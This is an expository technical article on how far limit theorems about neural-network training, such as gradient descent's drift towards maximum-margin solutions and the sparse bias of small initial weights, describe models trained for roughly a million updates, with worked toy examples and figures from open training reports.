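# Asymptotic training theory at finite compute, and the safety methods that rely on it

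## What do training theorems take to the limit, and how much training do real models get?

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable parameters, called weights, which training sets from examples. For most networks of practical interest, nobody can work out in advance what weights training will produce, so mathematicians usually study idealised cases, such as a training run that never stops or a network of infinite width. Their results are called limit theorems. How much an engineer can learn from a limit theorem about a network that trained for six weeks depends on how quickly training approaches the limit, and the theorem's main statement often omits that rate.

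This matters for AI safety because the case for some safety methods depends on what training would reach if it never stopped. An asymptotic guarantee, for example, is a proof that a training process meets a specification if it gets enough data, time and network capacity. But developers stop training after a finite number of steps, and the guarantee doesn't show whether the model meets the specification by then.

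### Loss, gradient descent and gradient flow

The loss measures how badly a network does on its training examples. For a network that predicts quantities, it might be the squared error. For a language model, it is the cross-entropy, which is the average over the text of minus the logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the token (a word or fragment of a word) that came next. A cross-entropy of zero would mean the model gave probability 1 to every token that came next.

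The gradient of the loss is a list of slopes, one per weight, recording how fast the loss rises as that weight rises. Gradient descent moves every weight a short way against its slope, recomputes the slopes at the new position, and repeats:

$$w_{k+1} = w_k - \eta \, \nabla L(w_k)$$

Here *k* counts the updates, *L* is the loss, and η is the learning rate, which sets the length of each step.

A model with two weights illustrates how this behaves. Suppose it predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and is trained on one example, with inputs (1, 2) and target 5. If the loss is half the squared error, the gradient is the error times (1, 2), so each update with learning rate η multiplies the error by 1 − 5η. With η = 0.1, the error halves at every step and shrinks about a thousandfold in ten steps. With η = 0.4, the factor is −1, so the error changes sign at every step but never shrinks. At any larger learning rate,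 it grows without bound.

Gradient flow is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, so the weights follow a continuous path, dw/dt = −∇L(w). In the toy model, the error then decays as e^(−5t), and there is no learning rate to choose. Taking *k* steps at learning rate η corresponds to a flow time of t = ηk. One step at η = 0.1 leaves 50% of the error, while the flow leaves 61% over the same time. At η = 0.001, the remaining fractions agree to four decimal places.

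### Many weights fit the same data

In the toy model, any pair of weights with w₁ + 2w₂ = 5 has zero loss, including (5, 0), (3, 1) and (1, 2). These three pairs fit the training example equally well, but for the new input (1, 0) they predict 5, 3 and 1.

Gradient descent nevertheless ends at one of them. Every gradient is a multiple of (1, 2), so a run that starts at (0, 0) can only move along that direction, and it stops at (1, 2), the fitting pair closest to the origin. The loss doesn't favor small weights, so the preference for them comes from the algorithm and its starting point. A run that starts at (2, −1) ends at (3, 1) instead.

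Implicit bias is the tendency of a training method to pick one particular solution among the many that fit the training data. Large networks often have far more weights than they need to fit their data, so a huge number of solutions fit, and many of them do badly on new inputs. Researchers study implicit bias largely to explain why trained networks still tend to do well. Implicit bias also matters for safety, because two networks with identical training loss can behave differently on inputs that training never covered.

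### The limits theorists take

Four limits do most of the work in this literature.

The most common limit is infinite training time, because theorists can often describe the endpoint of training simply even when they can't do so for the path to it. For classifiers they have little choice. Under the usual losses, a classifier that already separates its training data can always lower the loss further by scaling up its weights, so the weights grow forever and only their direction converges.

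In the limit of vanishing initial weights, all the starting weights are multiplied by a number α (the initialisation scale) that shrinks to zero. This removes most of the dependence on the random starting point, and in several simple models it leads training to a sparse solution, one with few non-zero components.

As the step size goes to zero, gradient descent becomes gradient flow. Theorists take this limit because they can then use calculus and don't have to account for overshooting.

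In the infinite-width limit, the number of units in each layer grows without bound. Under one common scaling of the weights, the network then behaves like a linear model around its initial weights. A fixed measure of similarity between inputs, the neural tangent kernel, governs training throughout, which makes the equations solvable.

Many results take two of these limits together, and their order can change the answer. For example, αk/(1 + αk) tends to 1 if α is fixed and *k* goes to infinity, but it tends to 0 if *k* is fixed and α goes to zero. A real run has a particular α and *k*, so we need to know the size of αk to tell which limit, if either, describes it.

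### Endpoint, rate and constants

It helps to separate a limit theorem's endpoint, rate and constants. The endpoint is where training goes. The rate is how fast the remaining distance shrinks as the number of steps, k, grows. The constants multiply the rate and typically depend on the data, the architecture and the starting weights. A bound written as O(1/k) means "at most some constant times 1/k", so it gives the rate without giving the constant.

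The convergence rate alone can decide whether a theorem is useful in practice. If the distance from the endpoint after k steps is 1/k, getting within 0.001 takes 1,000 steps. If the distance is 1/ln k, it takes e^1000 steps, a number with 435 digits. The endpoint is the same in both cases, and a paper could describe either result as "training converges to the solution".

Constants can also make convergence very slow, even when the rate is excellent. The toy model above converges exponentially, and at a learning rate of 0.0004 it takes roughly 3,450 steps to cut its error a thousandfold. If the inputs are measured in different units, so that (1, 2) becomes (0.001, 0.002), the theorem still guarantees exponential convergence, but the decay constant is a million times smaller and the same reduction takes about 3.5 billion steps.

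### One documented training run

The companies behind the strongest models do not publish their full training recipes, so the figures have to come from open recipes. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (Liu, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model with 16 billion weights, of which 2.8 billion are active for any one token. The model's main training stage, pre-training, covered 7.1 trillion tokens. Each update averaged the gradient over 4,096 sequences of 4,096 tokens, or about 16.8 million tokens, which works out to roughly 423,000 updates.

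The learning rate rose over the first 2,000 updates to a peak of 0.0004, stayed there for most of the run, and fell towards 0.00004 at the end. The optimiser was AdamW, a variant of gradient descent that rescales each weight's step according to the size of its recent gradients, so the step counts worked out above for plain gradient descent do not apply to it directly.

AdamW also applies weight decay, which shrinks all weights by a small fraction at every step, so a theorem about training without weight decay describes a different process. The fraction is the learning rate η times a coefficient λ, which Liu and colleagues set to 0.1. At the peak learning rate, that is 0.00004 per update, so weight decay acts over a timescale of 1/(ηλ) = 25,000 updates. The run lasted about 17 of these timescales, or somewhat fewer after allowing for the lower learning rate at the end. By this measure, real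 training is long, and the direct contribution of the starting weights has almost vanished by the end.

The training loss ended at roughly 1.7, which corresponds to an average probability of about 18% on the correct next token (a geometric average, since e^(−1.7) ≈ 0.18). Much of the remaining loss is probably irreducible, because even a perfect reader often can't be certain of the next word. Many theorems about implicit bias start from the point when a network has fitted all its training data, which this training run never reached.

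Repeating data matters for the same reason, since a model that sees each text only once has little chance to memorise it. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports a training schedule of exactly one pass over a 5.93-trillion-token mix for its 7-billion-weight model. The 32-billion-weight version stopped at 5.5 trillion tokens, short of a full pass. The mix left out the lowest-quality 40% of each web topic and included the best text up to seven times, so some documents were still repeated within one pass.

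How close to finished is a run like this when it stops? Another set of open models gives some idea. The K2 Team (2026), in *K2-Horizon*, trained a flagship with about 375 billion weights in two phases, changing the data mix between them. Over the first 100 updates of the second phase the loss averaged 1.10. It fell to 1.01 by update 50,000, and the remaining 190,000 updates brought it only to 0.98. The curve had flattened without having arrived anywhere in the sense of a limit theorem. The learning rate was still at its peak, too, so the weights had no opportunity to settle; the team averaged the last few saved copies of the model as a substitute for lowering it. (The 0.98 and the 1.7 are not comparable, because the two models split text into tokens differently and trained on different data.)

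### The reference budget

Converting a convergence rate into a number requires a number of steps. The one used from here on is the reference budget of one million weight updates. The open recipes cluster around it:

| Model | Weight updates in pre-training | Tokens (trillions) | Peak learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instella-MoE | about 423,000 | 7.1 | 0.0004 |
| K2-Horizon 375B | 450,000 | 15.1 | 0.00014 |
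| K2-Horizon 0.9B | 600,000 | 5.03 | 0.0008 |
| Olmo 3 32B | about 656,000 | 5.5 | 0.0006 |
| K2-Horizon 32B | 1,100,000 | 21.92 | 0.00015 |
| K2-Horizon 3.7B | 1,100,000 | 21.92 | 0.0004 |
| Olmo 3 7B | about 1,410,000 | 5.93 | 0.0003 |

OLMo 2 1B, an older small model and the subject of *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026), received more updates, ending its first training stage at update 1,907,359. So an estimate of a million updates is right to within a factor of about two and a half in either direction. The number of updates does not track model size in any simple way, because developers of large models tend to put more text into each update rather than make more updates.

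For most purposes, the factor of two and a half makes little difference. Under the 1/ln k rate, the distance left is 0.072 after one million steps and 0.069 after two million. Even under 1/k, doubling the number of steps only halves an error that is already one in a million. But a developer cannot multiply the number of steps by a thousand. According to Ettinger and colleagues, training the 32-billion-weight Olmo 3 model for 656,000 steps took about 44 days on 512 and later 1,024 specialised processors. At that pace, a billion steps would take nearly two centuries.

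But that budget is far too large for the later stages in which developers shape a model's behaviour. In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, a scoring procedure rewards some of them, and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. Liu and colleagues ran reinforcement learning for 1,400 steps, each on 512 sampled answers, with a learning rate of one millionth and no weight decay. An earlier stage, which trained the model on pairs of better and worse answers, works out at only about 440 updates. Ettinger and colleagues list 1,400 reinforcement-learning steps for their 7-billion-weight reasoning model and 750 for the original 32-billion-weight one, whose run they later extended by 21 days.

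Small learning rates also limit how far the weights can move in these stages. An update in the Adam family usually moves a weight by no more than about the learning rate, so the sum of the learning rates over a stage gives a rough ceiling on how far any one weight can move. For Instella-MoE, that ceiling is about 170 in pre-training and 0.0014 in reinforcement learning. The effect of taking fewer steps again depends on the convergence rate. Going from a million steps down to 1,400 multiplies the remaining distance by about 700 under a 1/k rate, but only doubles it under 1/ln k, from 0.07 to 0.14, because at that rate even a million steps don't bring training close to the endpoint.

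## How long does gradient descent take to reach the maximum-margin solution?

A linear classifier multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the products and predicts +1 or −1 according to the sign of the total. Let w be the vector of weights and z an example's input vector multiplied by its label (+1 or −1), so that the classifier gets the example right when w·z is positive. If some w gets every training example right, the data are linearly separable, and usually many do. These separators differ in margin, which is the smallest value of w·z over the training examples when w is scaled to length one. The margin is the distance from the decision boundary to the nearest example, and the maximum-margin solution is the separator with the largest margin.

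Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that gradient descent heads for that separator, even though the loss contains no term for the margin. Their theorem needs separable data, a fixed and sufficiently small learning rate, and a loss with an exponential tail, such as the exponential loss e^(−w·z) or the logistic loss log(1 + e^(−w·z)). From any starting point, the weights after t steps are

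$$w(t) = \hat{w}\,\log t + \rho(t)$$

The logarithm is natural, and ŵ is the shortest vector w for which w·z is at least 1 on every training example. It points in the maximum-margin direction. The remainder ρ(t) stays bounded for almost every dataset and grows no faster than log log t for the rest. As t goes to infinity, the first term grows much larger than the remainder, so neither the starting weights nor the learning rate affects the final direction.

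### Why the weights grow like log t

Under the exponential loss, each example moves the weights along its own z by an amount proportional to e^(−w·z). As the weights grow, the examples with the smallest w·z, which are those nearest the boundary and are called support vectors, contribute exponentially more than the others. Late in training, every step is therefore a positive combination of support vectors, and the sum of these steps eventually becomes much larger than the initial weights. Such a sum satisfies the optimality conditions that define ŵ, up to its length.

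The weights grow logarithmically because the gradient shrinks as they grow. If the weights are g times ŵ, each support vector contributes a gradient proportional to e^(−g), so g grows at a rate proportional to e^(−g). The solution of dg/dt = e^(−g) is g = log(t + C), where the constant C soon becomes negligible.

An example with two training points, z = (1, 2) and z = (1, −0.5), shows this. It uses the summed exponential loss, a learning rate of 0.1 and weights that start at zero. The maximum-margin direction is (1, 0). The first step goes along the sum of the points, (2, 1.5), which is 37° off. The second weight then rises until the two points' gradients for it cancel, at w₂ = 0.55, and stays there. The first weight keeps growing, roughly as log(0.165t). The angle to the maximum-margin direction is then about 0.55/w₁ radians, and it shrinks only because w₁ grows.

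After 100 steps the angle is about 10°. After a million steps w₁ has reached 12.0 and the angle is 2.6°. After 10¹² steps the angle is still 1.2°, and reaching 0.01 radians (0.57°) takes about 7 × 10²⁴ steps.

### The rates at the reference budget

From their theorem Soudry and colleagues derive a loss that falls as 1/t, a weight vector whose length grows as log t, and a misalignment (one minus the cosine of the angle) that falls as 1/log² t for almost every dataset. The angle itself falls as 1/log t, and so does the shortfall in the margin. With every constant set to one, the rates give these numbers:

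| Steps t | log t | Loss, 1/t | Angular error in radians, 1/log t | Misalignment, 1/log² t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 | 7.2 | 0.0007 | 0.138 | 0.019 |
| 10⁶ (reference budget) | 13.8 | 10⁻⁶ | 0.072 | 0.0052 |
| 10¹² | 27.6 | 10⁻¹² | 0.036 | 0.0013 |
| e¹⁰⁰ ≈ 2.7 × 10⁴³ | 100 | 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ | 0.010 | 0.0001 |

Squaring the number of steps, from a million to a trillion, only halves the angular error. The step counts in this literature also depend heavily on how error is measured. An angular error of 0.01 takes e¹⁰⁰ steps, but a misalignment of 0.01 takes only e¹⁰, or about 22,000, because misalignment scales with the square of the angle.

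Setting the constants to one matters more here than it would for a 1/t rate. If the angular error is C/log t, reaching an error of 0.01 takes e^(100C) steps, so the number of steps grows exponentially with C. In the two-example problem C is about 0.55, so 10²⁵ steps suffice, whereas setting C to one gives 10⁴³. Both are infeasible, but the gap between them shows that estimating training time on a particular dataset requires the constant as well as the logarithmic rate.

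In the two-example problem, the missing alignment reduces the margin very little. The margin is already about 89% of the maximum after 100 steps and 98% after a million. The theorem's endpoint therefore describes the margin at the reference budget fairly well, but it describes the exact weights poorly. The loss is a poor measure of the remaining distance to that endpoint. With constants of one, the loss has fallen to a millionth by the time the direction is still 4° off, and halving that angle requires the loss to fall by another factor of a million.

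### Rough alignment comes early

Bao (2026), in *Non-asymptotic implicit bias of logistic regression at early-stage gradient descent dynamics*, notes that the logarithmic rate describes only the last part of training, and that in simulations the weights point roughly in the maximum-margin direction long before then. Bao's theorem bounds the time to bring the misalignment with that direction below a tolerance δ by O(exp(exp(−δ))). Taken literally, this bound is of no use for planning a training run, because the expression lies between 1 and 2.72 for any positive δ, which leaves the time to be determined by the constants hidden in the O.

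The proof also works only for tolerances δ above a threshold that depends on the data. With inputs of length at most one and a maximum margin of γ, the threshold is never more than 1 − γ, and it falls to about 1 − √γ at best, when the average example lies almost exactly in the maximum-margin direction. On data with a margin of 0.1, the smallest angle the proof can guarantee is between 72° and 84°. On very easy data, with a margin of 0.8, it is between 27° and 37°. The learning rate must also be at most a small multiple of γ².

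The constants appear in one of Bao's lemmas. For gradient flow, the misalignment is below δ once

$$t \ge \frac{e^{A(e^{B}-1)}}{L_0\gamma^2}, \qquad A = \log 2 + \gamma^2 r_0, \qquad B = \frac{2}{\kappa\gamma^2}\,(V_0-\delta)$$

where L₀, r₀ and V₀ are the loss, the length of the weights and the misalignment at the start, and κ is a lower bound on how strongly the gradient turns the weights towards the maximum-margin direction. Suppose γ = 0.8, the average example has a margin of 0.9, L₀ and V₀ are both 1, and the starting weights are tiny. For δ = 0.3, an angle of 46°, κ comes to 0.14 and the formula gives a time of about e^(3,700,000). Discrete steps add a further factor of one over the learning rate.

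This is an upper bound, and real runs will be far faster, but the theorem doesn't show that early alignment takes few steps. The old 1/log² t rate, with constants of one, would give the same misalignment at six steps. Bao also proves a lower bound of the same double-exponential form, but its constants differ, so the shared form doesn't determine the actual number of steps.

Bao's simulations are more encouraging. On two-dimensional datasets with margins from 0.1 to 0.5, gradient descent needed 17 to 36 steps to reach a cosine of γ with the maximum-margin direction, 20 to 39 to reach √γ, and 115 to 195 to reach 0.999. The learning rate was 1/1,024 and the starting weights were close to zero. Since the gradient in this set-up can't be longer than the loss, which starts near 1, the weights had travelled at most about 0.2 after 195 steps, and the loss was still above 80% of its starting value.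 At that stage the weights point along the average example, so they aligned early because the average example in those datasets already pointed almost exactly in the maximum-margin direction.

In the two-example problem above, gradient descent does less well. Its direction is 37° from the maximum-margin direction after one step and 10° away after 100, and then it turns very slowly. Bao's theorem covers that problem only down to 63°, and the first step already gets closer than that. Still, most of the turning happens early, so somebody who needs only a rough match to the maximum-margin direction may well have it within a normal compute budget. Nobody has yet proved a useful number for how long gradient descent takes to reach a given angle.

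### Removing the slowdown

Gradient descent slows down because the gradient shrinks, so an obvious remedy is to divide each gradient by its length, which makes every step equally long. In the two-example problem, steps of length 0.1 would bring w₁ to 12 in about 120 steps. Ordinary gradient descent took a million steps to get there. About 550 steps of length 0.1 would bring the angular error to 0.01.

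Soudry and colleagues report a convergence rate of log t/√t for the normalised scheme in *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Nacson, Lee and colleagues, 2018). Later analyses found faster rates, and *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification* (Fan and Szepesvári, 2026) lists margin gaps of 1/t for normalised gradient descent and log t/t² for accelerated methods. If the constants are all one, these three rates give gaps of 0.014, 10⁻⁶ and about 10⁻¹¹ at the reference budget, compared with 0.072 for plain gradient descent.

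Aggressive step sizes work for the same reason. If the learning rate rises as the gradient falls, the steps stop shrinking, and the method approaches normalised gradient descent. A learning rate that is merely larger but still fixed helps much less. It enters the formula for w₁ inside the logarithm, so multiplying it by ten saves no more than taking ten times as many steps. (Fixed rates large enough to make the loss oscillate are a separate matter, which belongs with the question of whether training follows the gradient-flow path.)

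Changing the loss is riskier. Soudry and colleagues note that the weights do not converge to the maximum-margin solution when the loss has a tail that decays only polynomially.

### In deep networks the limit is only a stationary point

The theorem extends to homogeneous networks, in which multiplying all the weights by c multiplies the output by a fixed power of c. ReLU networks qualify if they have no bias terms. The main result, due to Lyu and Li (2019) and to Ji and Telgarsky (2020), is that gradient descent on such a network converges to a KKT point of the maximum-margin problem (summarised in Zhang, Zou and Cao, 2024, *The Implicit Bias of Adam on Separable Data*). Tsilivis, Gronich and colleagues (2024), in *Flavors of Margin*, proved a version for a family of optimisers with infinitely small steps. They showed that a margin suited to the optimiser starts to increase once the network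 classifies all its training data correctly, and that any limit point of training is a KKT point.

*The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (Gronich and Vardi, 2026) describes the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions as conditions of local stationarity. A stationary point is the maximum for a linear classifier, because the margin problem is convex, but it may not be the maximum for a network.

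A network with four weights can satisfy the KKT conditions without having the largest possible margin. Let the output be u₁v₁x₁ + u₂v₂x₂, and train on the single example x = (1, 2) with label +1. The weights u₁ = v₁ = 1, u₂ = v₂ = 0 satisfy the conditions, and their margin, the output divided by the squared length of the weights, is 1/2. Putting all the weight on the second input doubles the margin to 1. Gradient descent that starts with u₂ and v₂ at exactly zero never leaves the worse solution. A small perturbation would let it escape in this example, but the general theorem doesn't determine which stationary point a run will find. A safety argument that needs the largest possible margin therefore can't rely on this theorem, however long training lasts.

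Some evidence suggests that real networks show the same slow drift. Soudry and colleagues trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small labelled images, for 4,000 passes over the data without weight decay. The length of the last layer's weights grew from 13.6 after 50 passes to 27.5 at the end, while the training loss fell from 0.1 to 0.00003. Between passes 400 and 4,000, the error on held-out images fell only from 9.1% to 8.9%, while the held-out loss rose from 0.77 to 1.18. The loss rose because growing weights make the network's remaining wrong predictions more confident, which matters for deciding when to stop training.

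These theorems do not cover language-model pre-training, because it never fits all its data and weight decay stops the weights from growing without bound. Soudry and colleagues point out that if the penalty on the weights does not shrink to zero, the minimiser is generally not a maximum-margin solution. It is more natural to look for margin maximisation in a small classifier, or in a long fine-tuning run on a small dataset with weight decay switched off.

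### Adam has two limits

Adam keeps a running average m of each weight's gradient and another, v, of the gradient's square. With learning rate η, it moves the weight by ηm/(√v + ε) against the slope. The constant ε, 10⁻⁸ by default, prevents division by zero. While a weight's gradient is much larger than ε, m/(√v + ε) is close to plus or minus one, so the weight moves by about η however steep the slope is. When the gradient is much smaller than ε, the denominator is nearly constant and Adam turns into gradient descent with a learning rate of η/ε.

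Zhang and colleagues left out Adam's stability constant ε and proved that, on separable data, Adam converges to the maximum-margin solution in the max-norm, which measures the weight vector w by its largest absolute entry instead of its Euclidean length. Wang and colleagues (2022) had earlier kept ε positive and proved that Adam converges to the Euclidean maximum-margin solution, because the gradients on separable data eventually fall below any fixed ε. The limiting classifier therefore depends on whether ε goes to zero before or after training time goes to infinity.

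The two solutions can disagree on new inputs. With the single training example z = (2, 1), the Euclidean solution points along (2, 1) and the max-norm solution along (1, 1), and they classify the input (1, −1.5) differently. On this example, Adam starts in the max-norm direction and turns slowly toward the Euclidean one. This calculation assumes the exponential loss, a fixed learning rate of 0.001, the default ε, weights that start at zero, and no averaging of past gradients. Both weights grow at the same pace until e^(−w·z) drops to ε, after about 6,400 steps. Adam then behaves increasingly like gradient descent, but the weights are already large and the steps are shrinking. At the reference budget, the ratio w₁/w₂ has risen from 1 to only 1.21. It reaches 1.5, halfway to its limit of 2, after about 7 × 10¹⁵ steps.

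Fan and Szepesvári proved that this separation is general. If the learning rate falls as t^(−a), with a between 1/3 and 1, Adam's updates become gradient-like after on the order of (log(1/ε))^(1/(1 − a)) steps. At that point the classifier is still nearly optimal for the max-norm margin. Reaching a given Euclidean margin larger than that of any max-norm solution takes a number of steps that grows as a power of 1/ε, though they don't determine the exponent. At the default setting, 1/ε is a hundred million. If the learning rate falls as 1/t, the number of steps needed to reach that Euclidean margin is exponential in a power of 1/ε.

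They also trained a small neural network, with one hidden layer of 128 units, on 100 handwritten digits. Because the maximum margin is too hard to compute for a network, they used runs of gradient descent and sign descent (which moves every weight by the same amount) as reference points. With ε at 10⁻⁸, the network typically fitted its data by step 5, and the updates had become gradient-like by about step 3,000. After 100,000 steps, 70% of the gap between the two references remained, and none of the eight runs had settled past the halfway point. With ε raised to 10⁻⁴, three of eight runs settled past halfway, typically after about 65,000 steps.

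The theorem that neglects ε is the better guide for runs of ordinary length because, as Zhang and colleagues argued, people seldom train until the gradients get as small as ε. A rough calculation supports this, since a gradient of total length 1 spread evenly over 16 billion weights has entries of about 8 × 10⁻⁶, some 800 times the default ε. That ratio would fall if the gradient's total length were much smaller, so the theorem may not be the better guide for every very large model.

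The max-norm theorem also gives a weak guarantee at finite time. For a learning rate that falls as 1/√t, Zhang and colleagues bound the margin gap by a constant times d/t^(1/4), where d is the number of weights. At a million steps t^(−1/4) is about 0.03, but the factor of d makes the bound large for models with many weights.

The same split appears in homogeneous networks. Wang, Meng and colleagues (2020) proved in *The Implicit Bias for Adaptive Optimization Algorithms on Homogeneous Neural Networks* that Adam and RMSProp converge to KKT points of the Euclidean maximum-margin problem. According to Zhang and colleagues, this proof also depends on the gradients eventually falling below ε.

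### Muon and mini-batches

Muon, a newer optimiser for weight matrices, has the same problem. Its idealised form keeps each gradient matrix's singular directions but sets all the singular values (the factors by which the matrix stretches those directions) to 1. Fan, Schmidt and Thrampoulidis (2025) showed in *Implicit Bias of Spectral Descent and Muon on Multiclass Separable Data* that this version maximises the spectral margin, where the size of a weight matrix is measured by its largest singular value.

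Software instead divides the gradient by its length plus an ε of 10⁻⁷, then applies five rounds of a polynomial that pushes the singular values towards 1. Wu, Mansouri and Zhu (2026), in *From Spectral to Frobenius*, proved that with any fixed number of rounds and any positive ε, the limit is the solution that maximizes the Frobenius (Euclidean) margin, the same one that gradient descent reaches.

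The theorem doesn't show that Muon users get the gradient-descent solution at realistic budgets. For the logistic loss without momentum, it requires a learning rate of at most 4ε/(R²u), where R is the length of the longest input and u is at least 485 for the standard five rounds. With R = 1 and the default ε, that limit is about 8 × 10⁻¹⁰. A million steps at that rate would change the weight matrix by at most about 0.001, measured by the largest singular value of the change. However, in a toy experiment with the exponential loss and a step size of 0.05, Wu and colleagues saw the weights approach the Frobenius solution within 500,000 updates, sooner for larger ε.

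Setting ε to zero doesn't restore the idealised result either. In the same toy problem, the ratio of the two diagonal weights is 2 for the Frobenius solution and 1 for the spectral one. With ε at zero and the standard five rounds, the ratio stays between 5/9 and 3/4 forever. Wu and colleagues could recover the spectral margin by using a different polynomial and letting the number of rounds grow with the logarithm of the step count. Their formula requires 69 rounds per update at step one million.

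The results on Adam and Muon so far all assume that every step uses the whole training set. In *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data*, Baek, Song and Yun (2025) constructed datasets on which Adam without ε, trained on one example at a time, converges to the Euclidean maximum-margin solution instead of the max-norm one. They also proved that Signum, which updates each weight by the sign of its averaged gradient, converges to the max-norm solution at any batch size.

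Li, Tang and Zou (2026), in *The Implicit Bias of Steepest Descent with Mini-batch Stochastic Gradient*, consider that second result restricted because it assumes that the batches repeat in a fixed cycle. For randomly shuffled batches and a wider family of optimisers, including Signum and idealised Muon, they found that momentum leads to an approximately maximal margin. The gap from the maximum shrinks to zero as the batches grow or as the momentum averages over more steps. Without momentum, they could not guarantee even correct classification of the training data unless each batch was the full dataset. A correction that periodically recomputes the gradient on the whole dataset restores the exact full-batch limit but slows convergence. Language-model developers who make a single pass over trillions of tokens cannot practically compute that full gradient.

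## How small must the initial weights and the training loss be before sparse solutions appear?

For a linear classifier, the starting weights have no effect on the final direction. In a network with two or more layers they can decide which solution training reaches, even if the network can only represent linear functions. The simplest example is the diagonal linear network. It predicts a weighted sum of its inputs, β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …, but builds each coefficient β from several trained weights. Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2020), in *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models*, analysed a depth-2 version with

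$$\beta_i = w_{+,i}^2 - w_{-,i}^2$$

where every weight starts at the same value α. Each coefficient therefore starts at zero, whatever α is. At depth D, the squares become D-th powers.

### Why tiny weights lead to sparse predictors

The slope of w² is 2w, so gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to its current size. Under gradient flow and the squared loss, this gives

$$\beta_i = 2\alpha^2 \sinh(s_i), \qquad \sinh(s) = \tfrac{1}{2}(e^{s} - e^{-s})$$

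where s_i is proportional to the correlation between input i and the prediction error, added up over training. If α is large, small values of s are enough to fit the data, and sinh(s) is then almost equal to s. The network behaves like ordinary linear regression and finds the solution with the smallest Euclidean length. If α is tiny, s has to become large, and the coefficients grow exponentially with it. An input whose s is twice as large as another's then ends up with a far larger coefficient.

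The earlier toy example, with inputs (1, 2) and target 5, shows the change. Here s₂ is always twice s₁, and solving for the point where the network fits the target gives:

| Initial scale α | β₁ | β₂ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 0.92 | 2.04 |
| 0.1 | 0.155 | 2.42 |
| 0.01 | 0.016 | 2.49 |
| limit α → 0 | 0 | 2.5 |

The limit (0, 2.5) is the fitting solution with the smallest ℓ1 norm, which is the sum of the coefficients' absolute values. Minimising the ℓ1 norm tends to produce sparse solutions. Researchers call the small-α behaviour the rich regime. They call the large-α behaviour the kernel regime because the network acts like its linear approximation at the starting weights.

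### The penalty between the two regimes

Woodworth and colleagues found the exact rule for every α. Among all solutions that fit the data, gradient flow picks the one that minimises

$$Q_\alpha(\beta) = \alpha^2 \sum_i q\!\left(\frac{\beta_i}{\alpha^2}\right), \qquad q(z) = 2 - \sqrt{4+z^2} + z\,\operatorname{arcsinh}\!\left(\frac{z}{2}\right)$$

For small z, q is about z²/4, so when α is large the penalty is roughly proportional to the squared Euclidean length. For large z, q grows like |z| log|z|, so the penalty on a coefficient is roughly |β| log(1/α²) + |β| log|β|. Only the first term depends on α, and it dominates only when log(1/α²) is large. The penalty therefore approaches a multiple of the ℓ1 norm at a logarithmic rate as α shrinks.

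The α needed differs greatly between the two ends of the range. Suppose there are 20 inputs and the best solution has norm 1. According to their theorem, α = 6.8 is enough to bring the squared Euclidean length within 10% of its minimum. To guarantee an ℓ1 norm within 10% of its minimum, the theorem requires α below e⁻²⁰⁰, or about 10⁻⁸⁷. This condition is sufficient but may not be necessary. They also proved that for the penalty to match the ℓ1 norm within a tolerance ε for all unit vectors at once, α must be at most d^(−c/ε), where d is the number of inputs and c is some constant. With c = 1 and ε = 0.1, this limit is about 10⁻¹³ for 20 inputs.

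Yet in the toy example α = 0.01 was already small enough. *Implicit regularization in AI meets generalized hardness of approximation in optimization* (Wind, Antun and Hansen, 2023) explains the difference. It proves that, for any fixed set of inputs, the distance from the sparse solution falls at least as fast as a power of α. At depth 2 the exponent depends on the data, and at greater depth the distance falls as α^D. No single pair of constants in this bound works for all datasets, because such a pair would give an algorithm that solves the ℓ1 problem to any accuracy on every input, and no such algorithm exists.

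When two inputs are almost equally useful, getting close to the sparse solution can require extremely small initial weights. With inputs (1, 1.1) and target 1.1, the sparse solution is (0, 1). At depth 2, the unwanted coefficient β₁ shrinks only as α^(2/11), where α is the scale of the initial weights, so getting it below 0.01 takes α ≈ 10⁻¹¹. At depth 3, α ≈ 0.024 is enough.

Woodworth and colleagues had found the same advantage of depth in their penalty. Neither the large-α solution nor the small-α solution depends on depth, but from depth 3 onwards α needs to be only polynomially small. *Implicit Bias of (Stochastic) Gradient Descent on Deep Linear Diagonal Networks* (Bartolomaeus and Rauhut, 2026) quantifies this with a bound for networks with non-negative coefficients. With 100 inputs and a smallest ℓ1 norm of 1.5, and ignoring a correction for the step size, guaranteeing 1% accuracy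 requires the coefficients to start at about 10⁻²⁰² for depth 2 and 10⁻⁸ for depth 3.

Their experiments did not need such extreme settings. They generated 20 training examples from a rule that used 3 of 100 inputs, and started each coefficient at 10⁻⁵. Ordinary gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.005 recovered the three coefficients and left the others near zero. The bound also depended far more on the initial scale than on the step size.

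How small α must be also depends on the amount of data. In a similar sparse problem, Woodworth and colleagues found that α had to be extremely small when the number of examples was close to the minimum that ℓ1 minimisation needs. With slightly more examples, a much larger α worked.

A single α also doesn't capture the relative size of the layers. *On the Implicit Bias of Initialization Shape* (Azulay, Moroshko and colleagues, 2021) lets the two layers start at different values, u and v, and shows that the penalty depends on u² + v² rather than on the product uv. A network with u = 1 and v = 0.0001 has the same product as one with both layers at 0.01. But it has the same penalty as one with both layers at 0.71, so it is much further from the sparse limit than the 0.01 network.

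### In classification, the order of limits matters

With the squared loss, the weights stop growing once the network fits its data, so further training cannot undo the effect of the initial scale α. With the exponential or logistic loss, the weights keep growing and eventually outgrow any initial scale, so the solution depends on both α and the loss at which training stops.

*Implicit Bias in Deep Linear Classification* (Moroshko, Woodworth and colleagues, 2020) describes how the solution depends on whether the initialization scale α or the training time goes to infinity first. If α goes to infinity first, the network matches its linear approximation over any fixed training time, by a theorem of Chizat and colleagues (2019). Letting time go to infinity afterwards gives the kernel solution, which for a diagonal network is the Euclidean maximum-margin classifier. If time goes to infinity first,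 every finite α leads to a rich solution, and raising α afterwards changes nothing. At depth 2, the rich solution is the classifier with the largest margin relative to its ℓ1 norm.

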